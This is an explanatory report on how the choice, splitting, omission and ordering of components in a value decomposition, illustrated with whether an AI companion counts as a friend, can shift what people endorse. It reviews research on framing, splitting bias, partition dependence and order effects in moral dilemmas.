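# How the way a value is broken into parts steers what people endorse

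## What does a person accept when they accept a decomposition of a value?

Value concepts, such as friendship, harm, consent and wellbeing, guide evaluation and choice. Calling something a harm already gives a reason against it, and calling someone a friend means taking on certain duties towards them. People mostly use these concepts without defining them. They recognize a friendship by signs such as affection, time together and help in trouble, and they seldom have to ask which sign matters most, because the signs occur together in ordinary friendships.

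Some new cases show some of the usual signs of a value but not others. For example, a person who talks every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, may get a good deal of comfort from it, though very little about the relationship looks mutual. To decide whether this is friendship, people often break the concept into parts, see how the new case does on each part, and combine the results. Philosophers do this when they analyse a concept, and decision analysts do it when they compare options that differ in many respects. But somebody has to choose the parts, and different choices can give different answers about the new case even if they give the same answers about all the old ones.

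### Terms, and what a drafter chooses

The extension of a concept is the set of cases it applies to, so the extension of "friendship" is every relationship that counts as one. The criteria are the features people ordinarily use to recognise those cases. A decomposition is a proposal that breaks a value concept into components, with a rule for combining them and usually some worked examples. The drafter is the person or AI system that writes it. Endorsement is a person's considered acceptance of a decomposition, or of the extension it yields.

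The criteria people use for a value such as friendship are looser than the components of a decomposition. The criteria have no weights, and two people can share them for years without finding out that they would disagree about an unusual case. A decomposition includes some of these criteria, omits others, and specifies how far a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. That is much more exact than what most people mean by "friendship". Someone who endorses a decomposition because it sounds like friendship has probably agreed to something they had no view about before.

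A drafter makes at least five choices:

- Which components to include. A decomposition of friendship into enjoyment and reciprocity leaves out shared history, for instance.
- How finely to split each one. "What a person gets from it" can stand as a single line, or as separate lines for comfort, company and advice.
- How to combine them. The drafter may average the components with some set of weights, or demand a minimum on each, and must also decide how high a pass mark to set.
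- In what order to put the components, and the cases that go with them.
- Which worked examples to give, and which verdicts to attach to them.

Breaking a judgment into parts can stop one vivid feature from deciding everything, but it does not guarantee freedom from bias. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, observe that decision analysis exists partly to correct the biases of unaided judgment, and that analysts often run into the same biases when they ask people to supply the parts of the model.

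People might ask an AI system to draft a decomposition partly because the work is fiddly and a chatbot can return a tidy draft in seconds, and partly because AI itself produces many of the odd cases. Carlsmith, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, expects in the personal essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that people will want AI help in extending their concepts to a world that AI has changed. But a person who asks for only one decomposition sees one set of choices and has nothing to compare it with.

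### A worked case: friendship and the AI companion

Suppose a drafter breaks friendship into two components: what a person gets from the relationship (G) and reciprocity (R), meaning how far the giving runs both ways. Each has a score from 0 to 1. The drafter combines them by a weighted average, with weight w on G and the remaining 1 − w on R, and counts a relationship as a friendship if its total reaches 0.5. (The numbers are illustrations, not measurements.)

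total = wG + (1 − w)R

A familiar friend scores 0.8 on both components. The total is 0.8w + 0.8(1 − w), which equals 0.8, so the familiar friend passes whatever the weights are.

The person gets a lot from the AI companion, so G = 0.9, but little of it is mutual, so R = 0.1. The total is 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.8w, which reaches the pass mark of 0.5 only if w is at least 0.5. A drafter can therefore decide whether the companion passes by giving what the person gets slightly more or slightly less weight than reciprocity. Equal weights, which many people would consider neutral, put it exactly on the pass mark.

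The weights are only one way to move the result. A change of combining rule does it too:

| Combining rule | Familiar friend | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, w = 0.4 | 0.80, passes | 0.42, fails |
| Weighted average, w = 0.5 | 0.80, passes | 0.50, just passes |
| Weighted average, w = 0.6 | 0.80, passes | 0.58, passes |
| Both components must reach 0.5 | passes | fails |
| Either component may reach 0.5 | passes | passes |

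Agreement on the familiar friend therefore does not settle the verdict on the companion. The total can be written as R + w(G − R), so the weight w multiplies the gap between the two scores and has no effect when they are equal. If both scores reach the pass mark, or both fall short of it, every weighting gives the same verdict. The weight matters only when one score is above the mark and the other is below it. Ordinary friends and strangers are mostly not like that, so a person who tests the decomposition on them will find that it works every time but will learn nothing about w.

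Testing the weighting on harder familiar cases rules out some values of w, but not enough to settle the case of the companion. A fan may get great pleasure from a singer who has never heard of them (G = 0.7, R = 0). The total is 0.7w, so if people are sure that this is not friendship, w must be below about 0.71. A friend with a long illness may have little to offer, though the loyalty on both sides is strong (G = 0.3, R = 0.9). The total is 0.9 − 0.6w, so if people are sure that this is still friendship, w can be at most about 0.67. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both pass these tests but give opposite verdicts on the companion.

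A familiar case with the same scores as the companion would work better. A devoted reader of a dead author's letters might score G = 0.9 and R = 0.1, and anyone who is certain that the reader and the author are not friends has to set w below 0.5. But a defender of the companion can reply that the companion, unlike the author, answers. The defender is then asking for a third component, which reopens the drafter's first choice.

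The scores are also open to argument. For a good chatbot, 0.1 is far too low if reciprocity means attentive replies, but it may be too high if reciprocity means caring about someone at some personal sacrifice. A person who accepts "reciprocity" as a component may not have noticed that the word can mean either.

### Framing effects

This arithmetic shows that a drafter's choices can change the verdict, but not whether people accept the verdict they are led to. The main reason to suspect that they might is the research on framing effects, which are changes in judgment that come from how someone presents a question or option.

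The classic demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group, of 152, read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group, of 155, read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme.

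Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life gained or lost makes a little less impression than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure programme. By the same reasoning, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. Changing the wording from "saved" to "die" shifts the starting point and so changes which programme people prefer.

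The risky-choice framing effect is well supported. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) puts it at about d = 0.60, where d is the gap between two groups in units of their spread. That is roughly equivalent to raising a success rate from 36% to 64%. One of the surveys behind that figure covered more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

The cause of the framing effect is less clear. The standard wording mentions either the 200 people the sure programme saves or the 400 it does not, but not both. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults problems of this type about disease, drought, investment and wildfire. With the standard wording, 23.8% took the gamble in the "saved" version and 47.5% in the "die" version. When the descriptions gave both the good and the bad side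 of each option, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, which reduced the gap from nearly 24 percentage points to about 10. Much of the classic effect seems to depend on which half of the outcome the writer mentions, but a smaller part remains when the writer mentions both.

This evidence is suggestive at most for decompositions, because the participants chose between programmes and were not asked whether a case falls under a concept. Framing effects also vary between tasks. Kühberger finds very small and mostly non-significant effects for messages that stress either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it. Tversky and Kahneman report a slightly closer parallel from an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, about an imaginary vaccine that would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described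 as working in half of all cases than when it was described as working fully against one of two equally likely strains with the same symptoms. Both descriptions offer the same protection, but the second divides the disease into two parts and covers one of them completely.

### Same content or different considerations?

Researchers distinguish equivalence framing, which puts the same content in different words (as in the disease problem), from emphasis framing, which brings different considerations forward. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) illustrates the difference with poverty. A politician can say that 100 families lost their homes each day last year or that 36,500 lost them over the whole year, and the two statements are equivalent. (The entry prints 3,650, a multiplication error.) But a politician who talks about children's right to safe housing draws attention to something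 different from one who talks about the cost of emergency shelters.

Splitting a component comes close to equivalence framing. Suppose the drafter replaces G with comfort, company and advice. If these three cover the same things as G and share its original weight, the companion's total stays the same, and a reader who now likes the companion more is responding to the layout. In practice, splitting G may also change its weight. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) notes that earlier experiments suggest an attribute gets more weight when it is split.

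A value and its decomposition are only close to equivalent. The parts rarely match the whole exactly, and a reader who had never thought of advice as part of friendship learns something from seeing it on the list. Brugman also points out that even logically equivalent wordings can convey different information, because a speaker's choice of words is a clue to what the speaker thinks. If a list of the parts of friendship has three lines on what a person gets and one on reciprocity, the drafter seems to care more about what a person gets. It may be sensible to take that hint if the drafter has good judgment about friendship, but not if the three lines are an accident of formatting.

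Choosing different components, on the other hand, is emphasis framing. A drafter who replaces reciprocity with honesty, or adds a component for whether either side could walk away, changes the considerations presented. The usual charge of irrationality does not apply here, because it rests on description invariance, the principle that a person's preference between the same options should not depend on how they are described. Kühberger notes that this principle covers only equivalent options, and that researchers have not treated emphasis effects as irrational.

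The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, whom Kühberger discusses, thinks it can be rational to value the same act differently under different descriptions. In the Greek story, Agamemnon can see killing his daughter Iphigenia as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. He knows that both describe the same act, but they bring out different reasons. Kühberger is wary of extending this argument to descriptions that are simply equivalent, because it is harder to defend liking a project more when it is described as having a 70% chance of success than when it is described as having a 30% chance of failure.

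A change of mind after reading a decomposition is sometimes clearly an error, but not always. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people faced two money decisions side by side, and 73% chose a sure gain of $240 in one and a gamble that risked losing $1,000 in the other. When 86 other people saw the combined outcomes, all of them rejected that pair because another was $10 better whether the gamble succeeded or failed. Judging the decisions separately had led most people to a combination that nobody wanted when it was presented as a whole, and seeing the combined outcomes was enough to show which choice to give up. The disease problem can't be resolved this way. Tversky and Kahneman say it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should abandon, and they decline to call such reversals necessarily irrational.

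Suppose someone first denies that an AI companion can be a friend and then, after reading a decomposition, agrees that it can. They have gained little reason to change their mind if the drafter merely listed the benefits on three lines instead of one, but they may well have improved their view if the drafter raised a consideration that they had overlooked and now think important. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) maintain in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. If so, the person's first answer may never have been firm.

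## Does the choice of components change the verdict?

The verdict on the AI companion depended on w, the weight given to what a person gets from a relationship (G) relative to reciprocity (R), and familiar cases did not settle what w should be. If people already had a firm weight in mind for G, it would hardly matter how the drafter broke G into parts, because they would divide that same weight among comfort, company and advice. Decision analysts have been testing since the 1980s whether people do this, and on average people do not.

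### Splitting a component

A decision analyst comparing sites for a power station might draw a value tree, with a few broad objectives at the top and more specific attributes under each. The person judging the sites gives every attribute a weight. The weights add up to one, and an objective's weight is the sum of its attributes' weights. An objective that deserves a weight of 0.4 should get 0.4 whether it has one attribute or three.

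Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight trees with three objectives divided into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. In a tree with four attributes, for example, one objective has two. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. This tendency to give an objective more total weight when it appears as several sub-parts is called the splitting bias.

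The bias appeared with several ways of eliciting weights. In some methods, people give a number for each attribute. In others, they judge whole options, and the weights are inferred from those judgments, much as the fan and the sick friend put limits on w. The bias was somewhat weaker with methods based on whole options. Weber and colleagues attributed the bias to attention, because attributes that the tree spells out are more salient and come to mind more easily.

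Later experiments also found that splitting changes weights. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed five studies of the splitting bias, and all five reported different weights for split and unsplit objectives. The bias has appeared even when experimenters told people to avoid it.

These results are less clear evidence about any one person. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen object that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from the averages of large groups, and average weights tend towards equality whatever the individuals think. If half of a group gives G a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, a weight that nobody gave. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports a group whose average weight for one objective rose from about a half to 0.64 when the objective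 was split into four attributes. One member's weight barely changed, from 0.77 when the objective was whole to 0.79 when it was split.

The bias remains despite this objection. Pöyhönen and colleagues looked at individuals and found that the structure of the tree changed people's weights, but the change depended on the person and the tree. Splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it.

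Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use numbers to express little more than a ranking. Someone asked to start by giving 10 points to the least important of four attributes may answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. If asked instead to start by giving 100 to the most important, the same person may answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is the same, but once the analyst scales the points to add up to one, the top attribute has a weight of 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

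The same habit can change a verdict on friendship. Imagine two readers who give 10 points to the least important line and go up in tens. One thinks reciprocity matters more than what a person gets, so R has 20 points, G has 10, and w, the weight on G, is 0.33. The other thinks the opposite, so w is 0.67. Now the drafter splits G into comfort, company and advice. Both readers may feel that reciprocity matters more than any one of these, so both give it 40 points and give the other three lines 30, 20 and 10. Both now have a w of 0.60, although neither has changed their mind. The first reader's total for the companion rises from 0.37 to 0.58, which turns a fail into a pass. The second reader's weight on G falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

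### Starting from equal weights

A different explanation comes from Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. In their model, people first spread the weight equally over the lines in front of them, then adjust towards what they really think, and stop too soon. Psychologists call this habit anchor-and-adjust. A simple version of it is:

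stated weight = a × (true weight) + (1 − a) × (share of the lines)

Here a is how far the person adjusts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

Suppose someone's true weight on G is 0.4, so the companion should fail with a total of 0.42, and they adjust halfway (a = 0.5). Like the scores, these numbers are illustrative. If the drafter splits G into three parts and leaves R whole, G has three of the four lines, so its weight starts at 0.75 and moves halfway to 0.4, ending at 0.575. The companion still scores 0.9 on each part of G and 0.1 on R, so it passes with a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.575 = 0.56. If the drafter splits R instead, G's weight starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.325, and the companion fails with a total of 0.36.

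| Lines the person sees | Starting weight on G | Stated weight on G | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and R both whole | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.46, fails |
| G in three parts, R whole | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.56, passes |
| G whole, R in three parts | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.36, fails |

Splitting G into just two parts would also be enough, with a total of about 0.53. But the result depends on how far the person adjusts from the starting point toward their true weight. With G in three parts, someone who adjusts more than about 71% of the way will still fail the companion.

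Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the electricity system. Each employee weighted the attributes twice, once all together and once by working through the tree level by level. The two sets of weights differed in the way the model predicts. Comparing two sets from the same person gives better evidence about individuals than comparing group averages, and the participants knew the industry.

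In the simple model, weighting level by level protects against splitting. A person who weighs G against R before dividing G starts with a weight of 0.5 on G, however many parts G has. But Marttunen and colleagues analysed the weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions and found signs that lopsided trees affect level-by-level weighting too. One possible reason is that people avoid giving very high or very low weights to the main objectives. Each sub-part then gets more weight when its objective has few of them.

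The same 61 cases gave no evidence that people tend to weight everything equally. This counts against the simplest form of the idea, in which people leave the weights where they started. It counts less against Jacobi and Hobbs's model, which allows quite unequal weights as long as they are closer together than the person's real ones. But a person's "true" weight can't be measured without asking for it. The model estimates it from answers to differently structured questions, and if the person had no settled weight to begin with, there may be no true weight for the adjustment to fall short of.

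### Leaving a component out

The breakdowns discussed so far divide the value differently but cover the same content. A drafter can also leave something out, and people are bad at noticing when this happens.

The classic evidence concerns cars. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a diagram that engineers call a fault tree, which sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing, and anyone who kept the missing causes in mind should have moved them to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the averages:

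| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Most of the missing share went to the branches that remained. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and they put 22.7% under "all other problems" when the figure should have been 61.1%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better than the students. Those who saw a pruned tree put 21.5% under "all other problems", but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%.

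Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, but that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. If the same holds for values, writing a long paragraph about comfort would change the verdict less than giving comfort its own line.

In the pruned tree above, the students raised the battery, fuel and engine figures in nearly the same proportions, with the battery about 1.4 times as important as the fuel system in both versions. The fit was looser in the other pruned tree. Suppose readers of a decomposition do the same. Someone divides friendship into three components, weighted 0.4 for what a person gets, 0.3 for reciprocity and 0.3 for shared history. An AI companion that they installed last week scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on these, for a total of 0.42. If the drafter leaves out shared history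 and the reader scales up the other two weights to fill the gap, the weight on what a person gets rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the companion passes with a total of 0.56.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three explanations for why people under-use the last branch. Roughly, people may fail to think of what is missing (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters (credibility). The differences matter for decompositions because a reader who forgets about shared history has made a mistake, while one who assumes that a competent drafter left it out for a reason may be deferring sensibly.

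The analogy with values also has a weak point. A dead ignition stops a car whether or not a diagram lists it, so a count of actual failures could show the students' answers to be wrong. No such count exists for how much shared history matters to friendship. And the students' diagram had a line for everything else, which a decomposition of a value may well lack.

### Dividing the same thing into different groups

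The tendency towards equal shares is easiest to see when people divide money. It makes allocations or judgments vary with how the same options are grouped into categories, an effect that Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) called partition dependence in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. They found it when people gave money to beneficiaries, spread treats over future periods and chose from menus.

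In one of their studies, graduate students divided a university's financial aid budget among income brackets. Some saw five brackets up to $75,000 and one above it, while others saw one up to $75,000 and five above it. The instructions said the brackets were arbitrary, yet the share for families on $75,000 or less was 95.9% with the first set and 47.7% with the second. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the study with 121 people at another American university, mostly undergraduates, and got 94.7% and 49.4%. People clearly wanted to favour poorer families, since they gave the lowest bracket the most money in both versions, but they also gave something to every bracket they saw.

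In a similar charity study from the same 2005 paper, people gave an average of 21% of their hypothetical donations to an international fund when it was listed beside four local funds, and 55% when the four local funds were grouped under a single "local" heading. Those shares are close to one fifth and one half, as if people had split the money evenly among the headings.

Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, replicated three of the studies with 607 Americans online. The replication was preregistered, meaning that the researcher fixed the plan before collecting the data. The effect in the financial aid study fell from d = 3.54 to 2.12, which is still very large. The charity effect fell proportionally more, from d = 1.34 to 0.43. Partition dependence also reappeared in a study of wine choices.

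One of the original studies, by Fox and colleagues, reported that people's choice of sweets depended on how the varieties were distributed across bowls, but this result has not held up. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) report three experiments with 300 participants. They found no clear effect in children and none in adults, even when they matched the original method closely. They do not doubt partition dependence in general, but their results suggest that visible grouping is not always enough to change what people take, at least when they are choosing sweets.

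Recent work on inequality is the most relevant because it asks people for moral judgments as well as allocations. In *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* (Bogard, West and Fox, 2026), 165 Americans said how wealth ought to be distributed in the United States. One group divided it among fifths of the population. The other group also divided it among five categories, but three of them were slices of the richest fifth. The ideal share for the richest fifth was 27% in the first group and 48% in the second. All participants had completed training on the key concepts and passed a quiz before starting, so misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain the result.

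The effect was smaller with other groupings. In another study, people gave the richer half 60% of the wealth when it was a single group and 68% when it was split into five. In a further study, participants were told how much wealth the richer half actually holds before they gave their ideal, and the effect remained. They gave the richer half 66% when it was split into two groups and 73% when it was split into five.

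Bogard and colleagues do not fit the anchor-and-adjust formula to these figures, so the estimates here are this report's own. In the study of fifths, an equal split over the groups gives the richest fifth 20% in one version and 60% in the other, a gap of 40 points. The actual gap was 21 points, which under the formula means people moved a little under halfway from equal shares to an underlying ideal of about 35%. That is close to the halfway adjustment in the friendship example. The study that compared one group with five implies an adjustment of about three-quarters. At that rate, splitting G into three would not be enough to pass the companion.

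The formula cannot fit the financial aid figures, because people's ideal share for families on $75,000 or less would have to be about 119% of the budget. So the simple version is useful for showing how a layout could matter, but not for predicting by how much.

### Expertise and strong preferences

Partition dependence seems to be weaker among people who know or care more about the subject. Fox and colleagues found a smaller effect among people with more relevant experience of telling the options apart, and among people whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily.

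The evidence on expertise is inconclusive. In Li's replication, experience with wine made no detectable difference, but the measure of experience may be partly to blame. Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed the replication plan in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), questioned whether the number of bottles people had drunk was a good test of expertise. Marttunen and colleagues mention a study in which people with more expertise spread resources less evenly. But the mechanics in the fault-tree study had extensive relevant experience and still overlooked most of what was missing.

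Strong preferences look somewhat more promising, but having a stake in the question is not enough. Xing and colleagues chose their university partly because financial aid had been a subject of protest there, and more than half of their participants received aid. Recipients gave slightly more to poorer families, but the brackets affected them about as much as they did everyone else. The effect also persisted in a second experiment that showed people both sets of brackets.

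A person can care a great deal about friendship or financial aid and still have no view on the particular number the task asks for. A view on how much reciprocity is worth compared with comfort would protect someone from being swayed by the drafter's layout, but ordinary friendships seldom require one.

### From weights to verdicts

These experiments are good evidence that the way something is broken into parts changes the weights and shares people state. Most of them did not test whether it also changes which cases people count as friendship, harm or consent, or anything similar.

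Unlike weights and budgets, which come in degrees, a relationship either counts as a friendship or does not, so a moderate change in weight alters the verdict only in cases near the pass mark. This offers little reassurance, because those are the cases for which people want a decomposition.

Another difference is that a single verdict cannot be spread evenly over categories, so the usual explanation of partition dependence does not apply to it. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein offered 299 people menus of films, books, magazines and charities and let them choose only one item per menu, with real prizes for some participants. Each menu had six items in two categories, with the items of one category on separate lines and those of the other together on one line. Across the four menus, people were 36 percentage points more likely to choose an item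 from a category when its items were listed separately. For instance, 85% chose an animal charity when the three animal charities had a line each, and 53% did when they shared a line.

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude from further experiments that people read the layout as a hint about what others usually choose. If a decomposition of friendship has three lines on what a person gets, readers might likewise take them as a hint about what most people think friendship is about, and not only what the drafter thinks. The layout could then affect the verdict other than through the weights. This is a guess, because choosing a charity from a menu is quite unlike deciding whether something is a friend.

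The fairness judgments collected by Bogard and colleagues come closer, because "fair" is a value concept and the participants applied it to a case. In one study, 402 people saw the same wealth distribution, but their ratings of how fair it was depended on how the researchers had grouped the population. The difference was no longer significant when the figures gave average wealth per percentile, which corrects for the size of each group. Another study kept the groups the same and changed only the measure. Support for redistribution was 56% when participants saw the total wealth of the richest tenth and of everyone else, and 71% when they saw averages. Fairness ratings in that study did not differ significantly, so people's policy views moved more clearly than their judgments of fairness. In all of these studies, participants applied whatever idea of fairness they already had to differently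 presented information, rather than deciding on a definition.

In the value-tree experiments the participants set the weights, but the drafter of a decomposition may set them before anyone else reads it. The simplest way is to count every line equally. If G is split into three parts and R is left whole, this puts w at 0.75 and the companion's total at 0.70, without any psychological bias. Readers then only have to accept the list. The splitting bias gives some reason to expect that they would, since people tend towards such weights anyway, but accepting someone else's weights is a different task from setting one's own.

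Finally, a reader can decide from the verdict that the decomposition must be wrong. Someone who is certain that a chatbot is not a friend will take a total of 0.56 as a reason to change the weights. The classic weighting experiments left little room for this because, as Pöyhönen points out, they were not interactive, and people did not revise their numbers in light of the results. Real projects might do better, but Pöyhönen adds that biases go unreported there simply because nobody checks for them.

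## Does the order of cases and components matter?

The order of cases and components does not affect the arithmetic. A reader who doubts a decomposition of friendship can test it on cases they feel sure about, such as the singer's fan and the sick friend. These cases put the same limits on the weights whichever comes first. A weighted total is also the same whether the drafter lists reciprocity first or last.

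In experiments on moral dilemmas, people's verdict on one case often depends on which case came before it. There is also weaker evidence that the order of the cases can change which general principle people accept afterwards.

### From cases to principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral scenarios, in varying order, to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics. An early account of the study, by Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, puts the number of philosophers at about 280. There were three kinds of pair:

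- Trolley cases. In the switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. In the footbridge case, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path.
- Moral luck. A drunk driver hits a tree, or hits a girl.
- Action and omission. Someone snatches a drowning person's life vest, or fails to offer their own.

Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. These are the proportions who gave the two trolley cases the same rating:

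| Group | Switch case first | Footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Order made a difference of 15 to 25 percentage points. Across all three kinds of pair, the effect was about as large for the philosophers as for the other groups.

The questionnaire ended with a question about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect of achieving it. Philosophers often use this principle to distinguish between the two trolley cases. The man on the footbridge is the means of stopping the boxcar, while the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting it.

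Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that after all the philosophers had read the same cases, 62% of those who had seen the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had seen the footbridge case first. The gap was larger when the order of the moral luck pair had the same influence as the order of the trolley pair. Endorsement was 70% when both orders encouraged people to treat the paired cases differently, and 28% when both encouraged people to treat them alike. For ethics specialists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

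Among philosophers, order also affected endorsement of a principle about moral luck, but not of one about actions and omissions. Among non-philosophers it was the other way round. Schwitzgebel suspects that many non-philosophers did not connect the abstract question about double effect with scenarios they had read much earlier. If so, readers of a decomposition might be more susceptible to order effects than these non-philosophers were, because a decomposition puts components and cases side by side.

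### Attempts to reduce the effect

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and one other, either the footbridge case or a version of it where a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

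Half of the participants were told to reflect by thinking of arguments on both sides and of how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and took about twice as long as the others. Reflection made people more likely to distinguish the two cases, but the order of the cases affected their answers as much as it affected the others'.

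The order effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect (77%), said they had had a stable opinion about them (40%) or claimed expertise (20%). Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller for other philosophers, at 42% and 52%, though the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

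The philosophers also answered problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. When the wording was about deaths, 79% took the gamble, compared with 32% when it was about people saved. Participants who then saw a problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to those the first wording tends to produce.

But the effect on principles did not reappear. Among philosophers, 59% of those who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 51% and 58%, a difference in the opposite direction from what Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted. The margin of error for the philosophers is narrow enough to rule out a shift as large as the 16 points in the 2012 study.

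The conditions were different this time, which may explain the failure. The disease problems came between the trolley cases and the question about principles, half of the participants were told to reflect, and half saw the trapdoor instead of the footbridge. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original and did not already know the earlier research. Their endorsement hardly differed between the two orders (22 of 40, and 14 of 26), but an effect of 16 points could easily go undetected in a group that small.

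The choice of cases did affect whether people endorsed some principles. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed double effect after seeing the footbridge case and 50% after seeing the trapdoor case, even though the doctrine treats the two alike, since both use the victim as a means. Philosophers' views on double effect did not differ significantly between the two versions, but their views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face did.

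The order effect on verdicts is well supported, but the evidence for an effect on principles comes mainly from one study. It is also easy to exaggerate how unstable people's judgments are. Most people could give the same answer in either order even when order shifts the results by 20 points, and Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across both Demographic Groups and Situations* that such judgments vary much less than early experiments seemed to suggest.

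### Why the effect runs mostly one way

Seeing the footbridge case first changes judgments of the switch case more than the reverse. In the 2015 study, where 7 meant extremely bad, the switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while the footbridge case averaged 5.5 and 5.2. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found the same asymmetry with 162 people. Approval of the switch case fell after the footbridge case (d = 0.60), while judgments of the footbridge case did not detectably change.

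This asymmetry could lead two people to opposite conclusions about double effect. One of them reads the footbridge case first and thinks that pushing the man is wrong. The switch case, which most people accept when they see it alone, then looks like another way of killing one person to save five, so this person thinks it is wrong too. They have no need for a principle that separates the two cases, and they reject double effect. The other person reads the switch case first and approves, but still disapproves of the footbridge case. They can use double effect to justify their different verdicts on similar cases.

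The order of cases could also affect judgments about friendship, though this is an extrapolation from the trolley cases. Most people are probably sure that the devoted reader of a dead author's letters is not the author's friend, and less sure about the AI companion. Someone who considers the letters first may then decide that the companion isn't a friend either, and endorse a stricter combining rule that requires some minimum of reciprocity. Someone who starts with the companion may accept it as a friend, then reject the letters on the grounds that the companion answers, and so endorse a new component.

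Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) point out in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* that a wish for consistency, the simplest explanation of these shifts, does not explain why the effect occurs in only one direction. A person who has just condemned one act may feel bound to condemn a similar one, but someone who has approved of flipping the switch ought to feel the same pressure to approve of pushing the man. The difference could arise because people hold the footbridge verdict more firmly, but then the firmness needs explaining.

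Wiegmann and Waldmann's own explanation starts from the causal structure of each case. In the switch case, two separate paths lead from the action, one to the group's rescue and the other to the death of the person on the side track. If the train happened to stop just after changing tracks, the group would still be safe and nobody would die. A person can therefore focus on the rescue and pay little attention to the killing, or the reverse. The footbridge case has a single path, on which the man's death comes before the rescue, so a person who traces how the group is saved has to consider the death too.

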